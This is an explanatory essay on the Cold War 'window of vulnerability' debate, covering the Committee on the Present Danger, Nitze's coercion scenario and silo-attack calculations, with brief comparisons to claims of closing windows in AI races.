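# The Window of Vulnerability Debate of the 1970s and 1980s and Claims of Closing Windows in AI Races

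## Missile silos, second strikes and what a strategic window means

The "window of vulnerability" was a claim about the nuclear balance that shaped American defence politics in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Its proponents argued that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate and numerous enough to destroy most of the American missiles in underground silos, and that the United States would have no good answer until new weapons entered service some years later. They warned that in the meantime the Soviet Union could attack or, more plausibly, use the threat of attack to get its way. Some people in the current debate over artificial intelligence (AI) reason similarly. They argue that a country's lead is temporary and must be locked in soon, or that a rival is close to a decisive technology and must be stopped before reaching it.

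In both debates, a window of vulnerability is a limited period in which a state is, or believes it is, open to attack or coercion until its remedies take effect. A window of opportunity is a limited period in which a state can gain by acting before an expected decline in its advantage.

### Surviving the first blow

The American strategic force of the 1970s was a triad of land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and long-range bombers. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) explains that each part had different weaknesses, so an attacker who found a way to defeat one would still face the other two. Submarines carried about half of the American warheads, and bombers carried about half of the destructive power, measured by the area it could devastate. The Soviet Union relied much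 more on its silos. In the Air & Space Forces Association's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981), Colin Gray, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, estimated that silo-based missiles carried more than 70 percent of the Soviet strategic force's payload but only about 30 percent of the American force's.

The three parts are meant to provide second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. The classic statement of the idea is Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), written at the RAND Corporation, a research institute under contract to the US Air Force. A journalist had suggested that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand warheads. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, a given bomber's chance of surviving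 the attack on it would be about one in a million. Deterrence depends on the force that remains after an attack. That force must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets despite whatever shelters the enemy has built. The later debate over silos was about whether one part of the triad, the land-based missiles, could survive an attack.

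Counterforce means attacking an opponent's weapons and command posts rather than its cities. A Soviet strike on American silos would be counterforce, and so would an American reply against the Soviet missiles still in silos. The main dispute was whether the United States needed the means for such a reply. The Congressional Budget Office set out the argument in favor, which was that a president might hesitate to destroy Soviet cities while American cities were still standing and Moscow held enough missiles in reserve to destroy them. Paul Nitze, a leading member of the Committee on the Present Danger, built a well-known scenario on this hesitation. Critics answered that even a strike confined to nuclear forces would kill so many Americans that Moscow would have to expect full retaliation. They added that an American force able to destroy Soviet silos in a second strike would be hard to distinguish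 from one built to strike first.

### Why multiple warheads favour the side that fires first

For most of the 1960s silos looked safe, largely because an attacker would use up more missiles than it destroyed. Suppose two countries each have 100 silos holding single-warhead missiles, and each warhead has a 60 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. A country that fires all its missiles destroys about 60 silos and has no missiles left, while the other country still has about 40.

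Now suppose each missile carries ten warheads that can each hit a different target, known as multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. The attacker can aim two warheads at every silo by firing 20 missiles. If the two warheads succeed or fail independently, the attack destroys about 84 silos. The attacker keeps 80 missiles with 800 warheads, and the victim has 16 missiles with 160. The numbers are invented and real attacks are much messier, but the direction of the change is right, and it is the same whichever side strikes first. This situation is called first-strike instability. Each side gains by striking first and knows that the other does too, so each has a reason not to wait in a crisis.

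A weapon that is both powerful and exposed makes this worse. The MX, a large American missile then in development, was one example. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that MX missiles could destroy over 90 percent of Soviet ICBMs if the United States fired first, but that in ordinary silos they would be increasingly unable to survive a Soviet strike and answer it. Soviet leaders in a crisis would therefore have a strong reason to hit them early. Soviet officers seem to have reasoned similarly about existing American missiles, taking the vulnerability that worried Americans as a sign of aggressive intent. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the high command saw from satellite photographs that American silos were poorly protected and close together, and concluded that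 the missiles in them were meant for a first strike.

One inexpensive remedy is to launch the threatened missiles before the attacking warheads land. This avoids losing them but risks firing them by mistake. Records posted by the National Security Archive (2019) show that officials argued over this option for two decades. Nitze, who took the threat to the silos as seriously as anyone, thought it "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. In November 1979, the American warning system falsely reported a Soviet attack.

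Whether a warhead destroys a silo depends largely on the warhead's explosive power and accuracy and on the silo's hardness. Analysts express accuracy as circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of the warheads aimed at a point will land, so a smaller CEP means greater accuracy. Hardness is the blast pressure a silo can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi) above normal air pressure. About 5 psi wrecks most houses, while analysts usually assumed that the silos of the Minuteman, the main American ICBM, could withstand 2,000 psi. By the Congressional Budget Office's figures, a one-megaton warhead with a CEP of 1,200 feet has less than an even chance of destroying such a silo. With a CEP of 600 feet, the chance is almost 90 percent. A warhead with that accuracy but only the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb has less than a 20 percent chance. Because the chance rises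 steeply with accuracy, a modest error in estimating Soviet accuracy could make a tolerable risk look alarming, or the reverse.

Throw-weight, the payload a missile can deliver, was the other number in constant use. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), usually called the Scowcroft Commission after its chairman, Brent Scowcroft, put the throw-weight of the Soviet ICBM force at about four times that of the American one. The Soviet missiles carried over 5,000 warheads, and the American missiles about 2,150. Throw-weight indicates how many warheads a missile could carry and how large they could be, but not how accurate they would be.

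### Leads and lags in AI

In the AI debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds it. Neither has an agreed test, so two governments could disagree about whether a rival had reached AGI. Compute is the computing power, mainly from advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Outsiders can estimate compute, as they can throw-weight, but both are imperfect guides to what their owners can do with them.

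People usually state an AI lead in months. If developers in one country reach a given level of performance in January and those in another reach it in September, the first country leads by eight months on that measure. It may have a smaller lead on another measure, or trail. An eight-month lead may also mean little difference in ability when models improve slowly and a large difference when they improve fast. A lead can therefore become more important in practice while staying the same length in months, and a lead that gets shorter in months may not be shrinking in any other sense.

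First-mover advantage is the gain from reaching a capability before a rival does. Nearly everyone agrees that it exists, but they disagree about how large it is and whether it lasts once the rival catches up. Much of the argument about AI windows depends on the answers.

### Three claims in one word

People who talk about a strategic window make three claims at once, and each needs separate evidence. They claim that one side has a gap in its defences, that the other side can exploit it, and that the gap will last only until some roughly known date.

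The American window of vulnerability combined a weakness in US forces, a chance for Moscow to exploit it, and a limited period in which it could do so. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) describes a common assumption of the late 1970s that Moscow would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with a fraction of its own. Proponents thought it could exploit this ability by attacking or by pressing harder in disputes around the world. They expected the window to open in the early 1980s, when more accurate Soviet missiles arrived, and to close in the middle or late 1980s, when the United States fielded its new ones. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, spoke of five to seven years.

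Each claim can be false even if the others are true. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces accepted the first, judging that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos. It did not accept that this exposed the whole deterrent, because submarines and bombers would remain, and it objected to treating the silos "in isolation". Its forecast also fit poorly with the third claim. The commission expected missile accuracy to keep improving, so that fixed silos would become steadily less safe and might not be reasonably survivable beyond the end of the century. A weakness that keeps growing is serious, but it has no closing date, and waiting a few years to put a new missile in the same silos would not fix it. Podvig rejects even the first claim, citing Soviet documents that were unavailable in 1980 to Americans outside the intelligence agencies, and probably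 to those inside them as well.

The second claim is the hardest to assess because coercion depends on what people believe. The commission wanted forces that would prevent the coercion that could occur if the public or its leaders merely believed a Soviet attack could succeed. On that view, a gap can be exploited even if it isn't real, so people who warn loudly of one may add to the leverage they worry about.

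Windows are easy to confuse with first-strike instability, but the political scientist Stephen Van Evera treats them as distinct causes of war (Van Evera, in *Causes of War*). When there is a first-move advantage, a state is tempted to attack preemptively to head off a strike it believes is imminent. When there is a window, a state is tempted to attack preventively, before power shifts against it, even if the other side is not planning an attack. Windows also do damage short of war, because a state that expects to weaken rushes its diplomacy and makes mistakes, or gives up on agreements that it expects the rising state to break later. Van Evera also argues that large windows are rare and that governments often imagine or exaggerate them. If he is right, a sincere and widely shared belief in a window is weak evidence that one exists.

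A window of vulnerability for one side, if real, is a window of opportunity for the other. Gray noted that Western analysts had moved quickly from the first phrase to the second, though they could cite no Soviet authority for the idea. He thought Soviet planners were worried that, from July 1986, the MX would begin to threaten the silos on which most of their payload depended. Any advantage they had would soon end, and a period of danger would follow. Von Hippel (2024) writes in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* that roughly this happened when the MX and the submarine-launched Trident II opened a window of vulnerability for Soviet silos, and that Moscow responded by putting many of its ICBMs on mobile launchers.

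So both sides can feel that time is running out. The leader thinks it must use its advantage before it disappears, while the side behind sees years of vulnerability ahead or fears that it will soon be unable to catch up. In an AI race, a lead of a few months could produce the same fears, and each side's haste would tend to confirm the other's.

### Chronology, 1974–1983

- 1974: The Soviet Union deploys its first MIRVed ICBMs, by Podvig's dating. The Congressional Budget Office gives 1975. The United States already has its own, the three-warhead Minuteman III.
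- 1976: A group of prominent hawks founds the Committee on the Present Danger. In the same year the CIA lets a panel of outside experts, Team B, reassess its intelligence on Soviet forces, and the panel takes a darker view of both Soviet accuracy and Soviet aims.
- June 1979: President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sign SALT II, an arms control treaty that limits MIRVs only moderately. Its critics object that it preserves the Soviet advantage in throw-weight.
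- November 1980: Ronald Reagan wins the presidency. Members of the committee go on to fill senior security posts in his administration.
- April 1983: The Scowcroft Commission reports.

The worry itself was older than any of these events. In the late 1950s Americans had feared a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Most of the evidence on either window bears on only one of the three claims. On whether a gap exists, calculations of a missile attack can show what would happen if the assumptions about missile accuracy, missile reliability and silo hardness were correct. Those assumptions come from intelligence estimates and can be checked against Soviet records opened after the Cold War. The nearest equivalent for AI is to measure the American lead by comparing models, chips and release dates, but there is no archive to check the results against.

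More precise figures for missile accuracy or months of lead do not show whether a rival could exploit a gap. Doctrine, or what strategists and governments wrote about the uses of nuclear superiority, is evidence of what people thought an advantage was for. An official review such as Scowcroft's can assess whether a weakness in one part of a force matters to the whole. The equivalent for AI is an assessment of what a rival could do with a lead, for instance whether it could disable another country's nuclear deterrent.

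There are three ways to study strategic windows and how people act when they think time is short. Historical cases can show whether states that saw a window closing acted on that belief, and whether the window existed. Game models work out which choices would be best under stated assumptions about the prize and the risks. Crisis exercises record what participants playing decision-makers choose under time pressure. Neither the models nor the exercises can establish that a real AI race has the payoffs their designers assumed.

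## The Committee on the Present Danger's argument

The Committee on the Present Danger based its case partly on missile accuracy, but mostly on claims about what Soviet leaders wanted and what an American president would do under threat. Evidence about intentions is harder to check than evidence about missiles, and critics began disputing the Committee's inferences almost as soon as its members published them.

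### A lobby of former officials

The two leading founders, Eugene Rostow and Paul Nitze, were Democrats with long government careers. Rostow had been under secretary of state, and Nitze had been deputy secretary of defense and had helped negotiate SALT I, the 1972 arms control agreements. According to the Hoover Institution's *Committee on the Present Danger records, 1976-1992*, a guide to the group's archive, the founders came together because they doubted the arms talks that presidents of both parties had pursued with Moscow. They took their name from a group that had campaigned for a stronger defense during the Korean War.

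The earliest Committee meetings in the Online Archive of California's list of its papers date from March 1976. The founders stayed quiet until after the November election because, Rostow recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Eugene Rostow, 1986*, they did not want people asking which candidate they favoured.

On 11 November 1976 the Committee issued a statement, "Common Sense and the Common Danger". It argued that the main threat to the United States was a "Soviet drive for dominance" based on an unparalleled military buildup, and that Moscow still wanted a world run from a single centre. The Committee called for more spending on American forces, but Nelson (1976) noted that it named no figure. One member, David Packard, thought real increases of 2 to 4 percent would be enough, while Nitze wanted more. Rostow told reporters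 that Soviet pressure would sooner or later cause a panic that could lead to war. He was still quoting the statement in March 1978, when he testified to the Senate Budget Committee (Journal of Civil Defense, 1978). He warned that if the country failed to act, its alliances would weaken and China might turn away.

The Committee first campaigned, unsuccessfully, against Jimmy Carter's choice of Paul Warnke as chief arms negotiator. It then campaigned with more success against SALT II. Members published pamphlets and testified in the Senate, asking it to return the treaty to the president for amendment. Rostow's main complaint was that the treaty limited launchers when it should have limited warheads and their destructive power. "Nobody's ever been killed by a launcher," he said in the 1986 interview. Nitze objected that the treaty would run until 1985, when he expected the nuclear balance to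 be worst for the United States because the MX would not be ready before then. Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Rostow maintained that, by the Committee's own count of senators, it already lacked the votes to pass.

Ronald Reagan had accepted membership in the Committee but took no active part. Powerbase's wiki page *Committee on the Present Danger* lists 32 members in his administration, including Reagan himself, CIA director William Casey, and UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. The Committee was soon disappointed in Reagan because he chose to observe the terms of SALT II.

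### Nitze's scenario

The missile argument came mainly from two articles by Nitze, "Assuring Strategic Stability in an Era of Détente", in the January 1976 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, and "Deterring Our Deterrent", in *Foreign Policy*, the following winter. He was not the first to see the possibility. Lambeth (1975), in *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat*, had already described a Soviet force that could disarm the Minuteman missiles while keeping a large reserve for coercion during the war. Nitze's contribution was to follow the consequences through to the president's decision. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, sets out the sequence, which he repeated and refined in speeches until 1980:

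1. Soviet missiles destroy most of the American ICBMs and avoid the cities. By the early 1980s, Nitze said in December 1978, this might take only a third of the Soviet ICBMs that carried multiple warheads and might destroy 90 percent of their targets.
2. The president still has submarines and bombers. These can devastate Soviet cities, whose people have by now left or taken shelter, but they cannot do much against the missiles still in Soviet silos.
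3. Moscow has kept back enough weapons to destroy American cities if he does attack.
4. He can therefore order a retaliation that brings about the death of his own country, or he can give in. Knowing that this choice lies ahead, he gives way earlier, in some crisis where nobody has fired anything.

Nitze cared most about the last part. He defined strategic stability as keeping down both the chance of nuclear war and the chance that either side would use its nuclear arms for "decisive pressure" elsewhere. A balance can be unstable by that definition even if war is very unlikely. He was less consistent about what the president would do after an attack. According to the biography, surrender was extremely unlikely in the scenario. But in a debate at Yale in 1978, Nitze argued that no president would order the retaliation and that Soviet leaders knew it.

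Few officials disputed that the silos were becoming less safe. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote to the Carter White House in September 1978 that Minuteman's vulnerability was "unpleasantly real" but that Nitze's scenarios were "highly implausible". The two judgments are compatible because the scenarios also depend on what forces the president would have left after an attack and how he would choose to respond.

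The claim that the president would have only city-destroying weapons had respectable support. James Schlesinger, defense secretary under Nixon and Ford, thought the warheads on the Poseidon submarine missile were too weak and inaccurate to destroy a silo. In the Pentagon's official history, the OSD Historical Office describes the 656 American submarine missiles as essentially useless against some 1,360 Soviet silos. But these missiles could still destroy airfields, naval bases and army depots, so the president would have had military targets to choose from. Bombers were accurate enough for harder targets, though they would take hours to arrive. When an interviewer asked Rostow why the country could not rely on submarines and bombers, he replied that Soviet air defences made it doubtful the bombers would get through. He agreed that the submarines were a good retaliatory force but stressed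 the word "diminishing", arguing that although retaliation was still possible, Moscow had less reason to fear it each year.

Nitze assumed that the president would see a difference between the attack he had just suffered and the one that would follow if he retaliated. Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War* reports the death estimates that critics relied on to question this assumption. Schlesinger had suggested in 1974 that a strike on American nuclear forces might kill hundreds of thousands of people, but his critics calculated a toll too high for anyone to call the war limited.

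Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, argued this point with Nitze in person in August 1977. Nitze held that a war with 100 million Soviet and 70 million American casualties was distinctly different from one with the numbers reversed, and that American leaders would act differently in the two cases. Brown told Carter that he disagreed. He thought that catastrophes on that scale were hard to tell apart and that the estimates were far too uncertain to support the distinction.

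Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, still planned for the scenario. They worked on limited nuclear options so that a president would never be left with only two choices, attacking Soviet cities or surrendering. Nitze did not know about this work, and the biography suggests that he would have disapproved. He saw the heavy Soviet missiles as the problem, and better American war plans would not remove them.

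### Counting what is left after an exchange

T. K. Jones, Nitze's former assistant, drew up two charts for the 1976 article to show that the balance was shifting. They compared Soviet and American throw-weight over time and projected a huge Soviet lead within a decade. The argument depended most on comparing what each side would have left after an exchange of counterforce strikes, which became known as residual potential. Nitze believed that the side with more left could dictate terms.

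In the invented example of two countries with 100 ten-warhead missiles each, the attack leaves the attacker with 800 warheads and the victim with 160, which changes the ratio from 1:1 to 5:1. Jones looked past the opening totals because they don't show this change. But the ratio doesn't show how many warheads remain. The victim can still destroy 160 targets, and an attacker deciding whether to risk that will probably care more about the 160 warheads than about the ratio.

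Nitze's own figures raise the same difficulty. In September 1979 he told Senator Frank Church that a Soviet first strike would cost the United States about 90 percent of its ICBMs, 35 percent of its submarine missiles and half of its bombers. Submarines carried about half of the American warheads, so if the losses fell evenly, roughly a third of the arsenal would have survived at sea. Friel (2012) puts the arsenal at more than 10,000 warheads during the years of the SALT II negotiations, which would leave more than 3,000 at sea.

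Choosing throw-weight as the measure also helped produce the alarming result. According to Friel's figures, the main Soviet missiles could lift between three and a half and ten times as much as Minuteman, but the United States had almost twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union. A chart of warheads would therefore have shown an American lead in the mid-1970s, when Jones's charts appeared. Nitze could fairly answer that he was measuring potential, since a missile with spare capacity can take more warheads later. But using throw-weight this way relied on a forecast of what Moscow would build and how accurate it would be.

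Jan Lodal, a former National Security Council official, replied to Nitze in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1976. His article, "Assuring Strategic Stability", disputed how much a large throw-weight disparity mattered. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, made what seems the most damaging point four years later in "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter". He argued that having more missiles left helps only if both sides keep firing at each other's weapons to the end, and the side that runs short accepts defeat while it can still destroy the winner's cities. Residual-force calculations don't explain why that side would accept defeat.

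Nitze had two answers. The first was that the forces left after a nuclear war would determine what followed, and that a Soviet Union with more of them could prevent American recovery and coerce the country for years. The second was that Soviet civil defence would reduce the threat to Soviet cities. At a meeting with Carter in July 1976, he cited a study in which American retaliation in the mid-1980s would kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. Brown and Cyrus Vance, who later became Carter's secretary of state, called this a worst case based on doubtful assumptions about Soviet shelters and American targeting. Even on Nitze's figure, about 12 million people would have died. At a U.S. congressional hearing on the subject that spring, one sceptic recalled years of talk about "gaps that never materialized or proved unimportant".

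Senators could not settle the matter. Nitze told them that two senior officers had found his 1979 figures consistent with the secret American war plan and with the Pentagon's model of a Soviet one, but members of Congress were not allowed to see either document.

### What Soviet military writings could show

The scenario was far-fetched unless Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war differently from Americans and would risk a weakened retaliation. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia who had led Team B, the outside review of the CIA's estimates, argued for the Committee that they did. His article "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" appeared in the magazine *Commentary* in July 1977. That October, The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported his forecast that the Soviet Union would lead in almost every aspect of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982.

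Pipes repeated his interpretation of Soviet strategy in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes, 1986*. He argued that after Stalin's death, Soviet planners concluded that nuclear weapons would decide any future world war. They therefore built large land-based missiles to destroy most of the American retaliatory force if war came or seemed close. They also invested in hardened silos, leadership shelters, evacuation plans and other measures to limit the damage from the rest. Pipes took this to mean that they did not believe in mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side can start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. He thought American analysts had missed this because they assumed that Soviet officers reasoned as they did.

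This argument had some merit. Fritz Ermarth's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* (1978) also finds that Soviet strategists wanted their country to survive a nuclear war and in some meaningful sense defeat its main enemy. But Ermarth adds that they wanted this in case deterrence failed, and expected the effort itself to help prevent a war. So the same texts could describe a country preparing to win a war or one trying to deter an attack.

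Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat who had served with the SALT I delegation, argued in *Mutual Deterrence and Strategic Arms Limitation in Soviet Policy* (1978) that Soviet leaders had come to accept mutual deterrence, and that instructions to officers about how to fight did not show that the leadership expected to gain from a war. Soviet political statements were less belligerent than the military manuals. Nikita Khrushchev dropped the doctrine that war with the capitalist states was inevitable, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View*, and Leonid Brezhnev several times called nuclear war unwinnable, according to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*. Such statements were easy to make, and the Committee gave them little credit.

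Pipes's position on American strategy creates a problem for his own inference. He supported Presidential Directive 59, Carter's 1980 order to give more weight to Soviet military and political targets, because he thought a country facing an enemy with a war-fighting strategy needs one too. If that is right, a country can adopt such a strategy for defensive reasons. A Soviet historian who read the directive the way Pipes read Soviet doctrine would have concluded that Washington thought it could fight and win a nuclear war.

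Doctrinal writings are good evidence of how officers expected to fight, what weapons they would ask for and what they taught their juniors. They were enough to show that Americans should not assume the Soviets agreed with them about deterrence. They are much weaker evidence of whether political leaders would start a war or gamble on a threat, because their writers did not make those decisions. The sample was also poor because, according to a Hoover Institution note on the literature, most Soviet professional military writing was classified and few American researchers had both the language skills and the inclination to work through it. According to the same note, Moscow tried hard from the late 1960s to persuade Americans that the two sides shared concepts, which is a reason to distrust the reassuring texts as well.

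Colin Gray noted in 1981 that no authoritative Soviet source supported the idea of a window. This proves little by itself, since a government planning to exploit a temporary advantage would not announce it, but it counts against anyone who argues, as Pipes did about the Soviet buildup, that "they tell us what it meant".

Gray accepted that the silos were vulnerable in theory, but in his article for the Air & Space Forces Association he gave reasons why Soviet leaders might not attack them. An attack would need superb timing, and the Americans might launch their missiles before it landed. The Soviet government's authority at home depended on success, so it could not easily survive a military failure. Communist doctrine also treated staking everything on a passing advantage as a grave fault, which it called "adventurism". Gray even thought that visible superiority might hurt Moscow by provoking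 the Americans to rearm.

### Coercion without an attack

The Committee could accept much of this, because its leading members did not predict an attack. Rostow said the Soviet Union was "not building these weapons to use them" and that its leaders feared nuclear war as much as anyone. In his view, they wanted a first-strike capability because nobody would dare to test the calculations behind it, and the fear would break up American alliances. Pipes thought the weapons were for both intimidation and fighting, but he too said Moscow did not want a war.

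Harvard International Review's *Implications of Soviet Strategy* describes the general reasoning. A country that would win the largest war can threaten to escalate any smaller one, and its opponent, knowing this, gives way at the start. Henry Kissinger came to hold a similar view. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, he spoke of nuclear superiority as meaningless in 1974, but in 1979 he thought that American superiority had been valuable and that the coming Soviet superiority was a cause for concern.

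This version of the argument is more plausible than one based on a surprise attack, but much harder to test. Jervis's objection still applies, since a threat to enlarge a war is only as credible as the prospect of winning the larger war without losing one's own cities. Nitze replied that Jervis had again attributed American attitudes to Soviet leaders. That returns the dispute to the doctrinal texts, which could not settle it.

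The Committee also cited historical events, chiefly the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Rostow described it as the only example of perceptions of nuclear strength visibly changing a political decision. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, and Khrushchev retreated. But by Rostow's own account, Kennedy had also assembled a quarter of a million troops in Florida, and the Soviet Union had no means of stopping a landing in Cuba. Because the United States had both advantages, this one case cannot show which of them mattered.

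Members cited the Soviet interventions of the 1970s, in Africa and then in Afghanistan, as signs that the nuclear balance was already making Moscow bolder. According to the biography, however, Brezhnev invaded Afghanistan more from desperation than from confidence. He feared that a government friendly to Washington would take hold on his border, and NATO's decision in December 1979 to deploy new missiles in Europe had persuaded him that détente was finished. The timing is also a problem for the Committee's argument, because Cuban troops were in Angola by 1975 and Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, but the Committee did not expect the American silos to become critically exposed until the early 1980s. Soviet leaders might have been acting on the trend in the nuclear balance, but the Committee had no Soviet source showing that they were.

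Rostow and Pipes themselves gave at least equal weight to another cause, American demoralization. Rostow thought Moscow saw weakness in an American government still shaken by Vietnam. Pipes said the 1970s were dangerous because of "what we were doing to ourselves". If Soviet leaders were responding to this demoralization, they might have taken the same risks even with every Minuteman silo safe.

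## Calculations of a Soviet attack on the missile silos

Figures like Nitze's 90 percent came from a calculation simple enough to do on a pocket calculator. Its five inputs are the explosive power, accuracy and reliability of the attacking warhead, the hardness of the silo, and the number of warheads aimed at it. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, writes that Nitze relied on these simple formulas in his 1976 article and that critics soon found he had left out important factors. The critics objected to the inputs people chose and to how much of a real attack the formulas ignore, though few objected to the formulas themselves.

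### From blast pressure to a probability

The first step turns hardness into a distance. Blast pressure falls steeply as one moves away from a nuclear explosion, and the lethal radius (LR) is the greatest distance at which the pressure still destroys the silo. According to Snyder, all the noteworthy research started from the same approximation:

pressure = 3,300 × Y/r³ + 192 × √(Y/r³)

In the equation, pressure is in psi, Y is the explosive yield in megatons, and r is the distance in thousands of feet. The most accurate Soviet multiple-warhead missiles of the early 1980s carried warheads of about 0.55 megatons. For a silo that can withstand 2,000 psi, the equation gives such a warhead a lethal radius of about 303 metres. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) also gives a radius of roughly 300 metres.

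At that range the first term accounts for more than nine-tenths of the pressure, so doubling the lethal radius takes about eight times the explosive power. Halving the CEP has the same effect without a bigger warhead. According to Hafemeister's physics teaching paper, *Science and society test VIII*, missile accuracy improved about twentyfold between 1954 and 1970. This would have let designers cut yields by a factor of 8,000 and still destroy the same targets, but American yields fell by a factor of about 100. The rest of the gain went into attacking harder targets and being surer of destroying them.

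The second step is the chance that a warhead lands close enough. If the misses scatter evenly around the silo in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the single-shot kill probability is

P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

P is 50 percent when the lethal radius equals the CEP, which follows from the definition of CEP, and about 94 percent when the lethal radius is twice the CEP.

Some missiles fail on the way, so the analyst multiplies P by the reliability, R. If the attacker aims two warheads at each silo and they succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying it is

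1 − (1 − R × P)²

A planner would take the two warheads from different missiles, so that one failed rocket does not spare the silo altogether.

The pressure needed to destroy a real silo varies with the size of the bomb and the soil around the silo. Snyder explains that a larger bomb's blast pressure lasts longer, so a silo might survive 1,000 psi from a 500-kiloton explosion but be destroyed by 1,000 psi from a one-megaton explosion. The Defense Intelligence Agency used a more elaborate method that accounted for some of these effects. Scholars who compared the two methods found that the simple one gave about the same number of surviving silos or slightly fewer, so the simplification does not explain the disagreement over the window.

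### The result for 1,047 silos

In this calculation, the Soviet Union attacks all 1,047 American silos with two 550-kiloton warheads each, 2,094 in total. Each warhead has a lethal radius of 300 metres and a reliability of 0.8. The calculation treats every silo as equally hard, although a few dozen held older Titan missiles and were much softer.

With a CEP of 250 metres, LR/CEP is 1.2 and its square is 1.44. One warhead then has a 63 percent chance of destroying a silo, or about 51 percent after allowing for reliability. Two warheads per silo destroy about 75 percent of the silos, and roughly 256 missiles survive. With a CEP of 370 metres, one warhead has a 37 percent chance, or 29 percent with reliability included. Two warheads per silo destroy only about half the silos, and roughly 524 missiles survive.

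The first accuracy is within the range that American intelligence estimated for the newer Soviet missiles, and the second is close to what Podvig found in Soviet records. If the surviving missiles carried the average number of warheads, the United States would have about 525 ICBM warheads left in the first case and about 1,075 in the second.

Changing the other assumptions one at a time gives these numbers of surviving missiles:

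| Assumption | CEP 250 m | CEP 370 m |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 2,000 psi, reliability 0.8 | 256 | 524 |
| Reliability 0.9 | 195 | 471 |
| Reliability 0.7 | 326 | 579 |
| Silos of 1,000 psi (LR 385 m) | 132 | 349 |
| Silos of 3,000 psi (LR 263 m) | 342 | 610 |

The result depends most on accuracy. Increasing the CEP by about half saves 268 missiles, while increasing the hardness of the silos by half saves only 86. This is because the CEP is squared in the formulas, while hardness affects only the lethal radius, roughly as a cube root. Reliability matters about as much as hardness over the ranges in the table. The Congressional Budget Office reported a general belief that reliability above 80 percent was very difficult to reach, and it used 75 percent for the new Soviet missiles.

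Under these assumptions, with a reliability of 0.8, the CEP would have to fall to about 180 metres for a 90 percent success rate. Even missiles that never failed would achieve only 86 percent with a CEP of 250 metres. Bunn and Tsipis thought the alarming figures in wide circulation came from calculations like this one, which ignored reliability. Their own estimate, with 75 percent reliability, was 72 percent, which agreed with the 70 to 75 percent that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff were then citing.

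### Two explosions over one silo

The first warhead's explosion could destroy or deflect the second, an effect that analysts called fratricide. The formula does not account for this.

Bunn and Tsipis describe the problem as one of timing. If both warheads arrive together, radiation from the first to explode destroys the other. If the second arrives a few seconds later, it meets a fireball, and then winds strong enough to hold a two-ton boulder in the air. A warhead re-enters the atmosphere at about six kilometres a second, so hitting a particle of a few grams would probably destroy it. Finer dust would wear away its nose cone and throw it off course. The larger particles take up to 20 minutes to fall. Silos in a Minuteman field stood roughly eight kilometres apart, close enough for the mushroom clouds to merge within ten minutes into one cloud over the whole field.

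The Congressional Budget Office compared two ways of attacking a silo with two warheads. The more ambitious is to explode the first several hundred feet up, which throws less debris into the air, and bring the second down to ground level with split-second timing. The more cautious is to set both to explode on the ground and treat the second as a spare in case the first fails to arrive. If each warhead is 75 percent reliable, the spare raises the chance that at least one arrives from 75 to 94 percent, but the silo is never hit by more than one explosion.

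For Soviet missiles accurate to 1,200 feet (about 370 metres), the study found that the cautious tactic would destroy about 54 percent of the American ICBMs. The ambitious tactic would raise that figure by 8 percentage points if it worked and lower it by 10 if fratricide proved unavoidable. Since nobody could test which would happen, the study concluded that an attacker would probably have to choose the cautious tactic.

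If the second warhead is used as a spare, at least one warhead arrives 96 percent of the time. With a CEP of 250 metres, the attack then destroys about 61 percent of the silos instead of 75 percent. With a CEP of 370 metres, it destroys about 35 percent instead of 50 percent, and 679 missiles survive. Fratricide therefore matters most when accuracy is mediocre and the attacker needs the second explosion.

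The Congressional Budget Office assumed 264 large Soviet missiles with eight 1.5-megaton warheads each, and ran the attack through a computer model that the RAND Corporation had built for the Air Force. The model varied accuracy, yield, reliability and hardness together over 25 simulated attacks, which gave a range as well as a best estimate. For the cautious tactic the results were:

| Soviet CEP | Silos destroyed, best estimate | Range with 90 percent confidence |
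|---|---|---|
| 1,500 feet (about 460 m) | about 40 percent | 30 to 55 percent |
| 1,200 feet (about 370 m) | about 55 percent | 40 to 70 percent |
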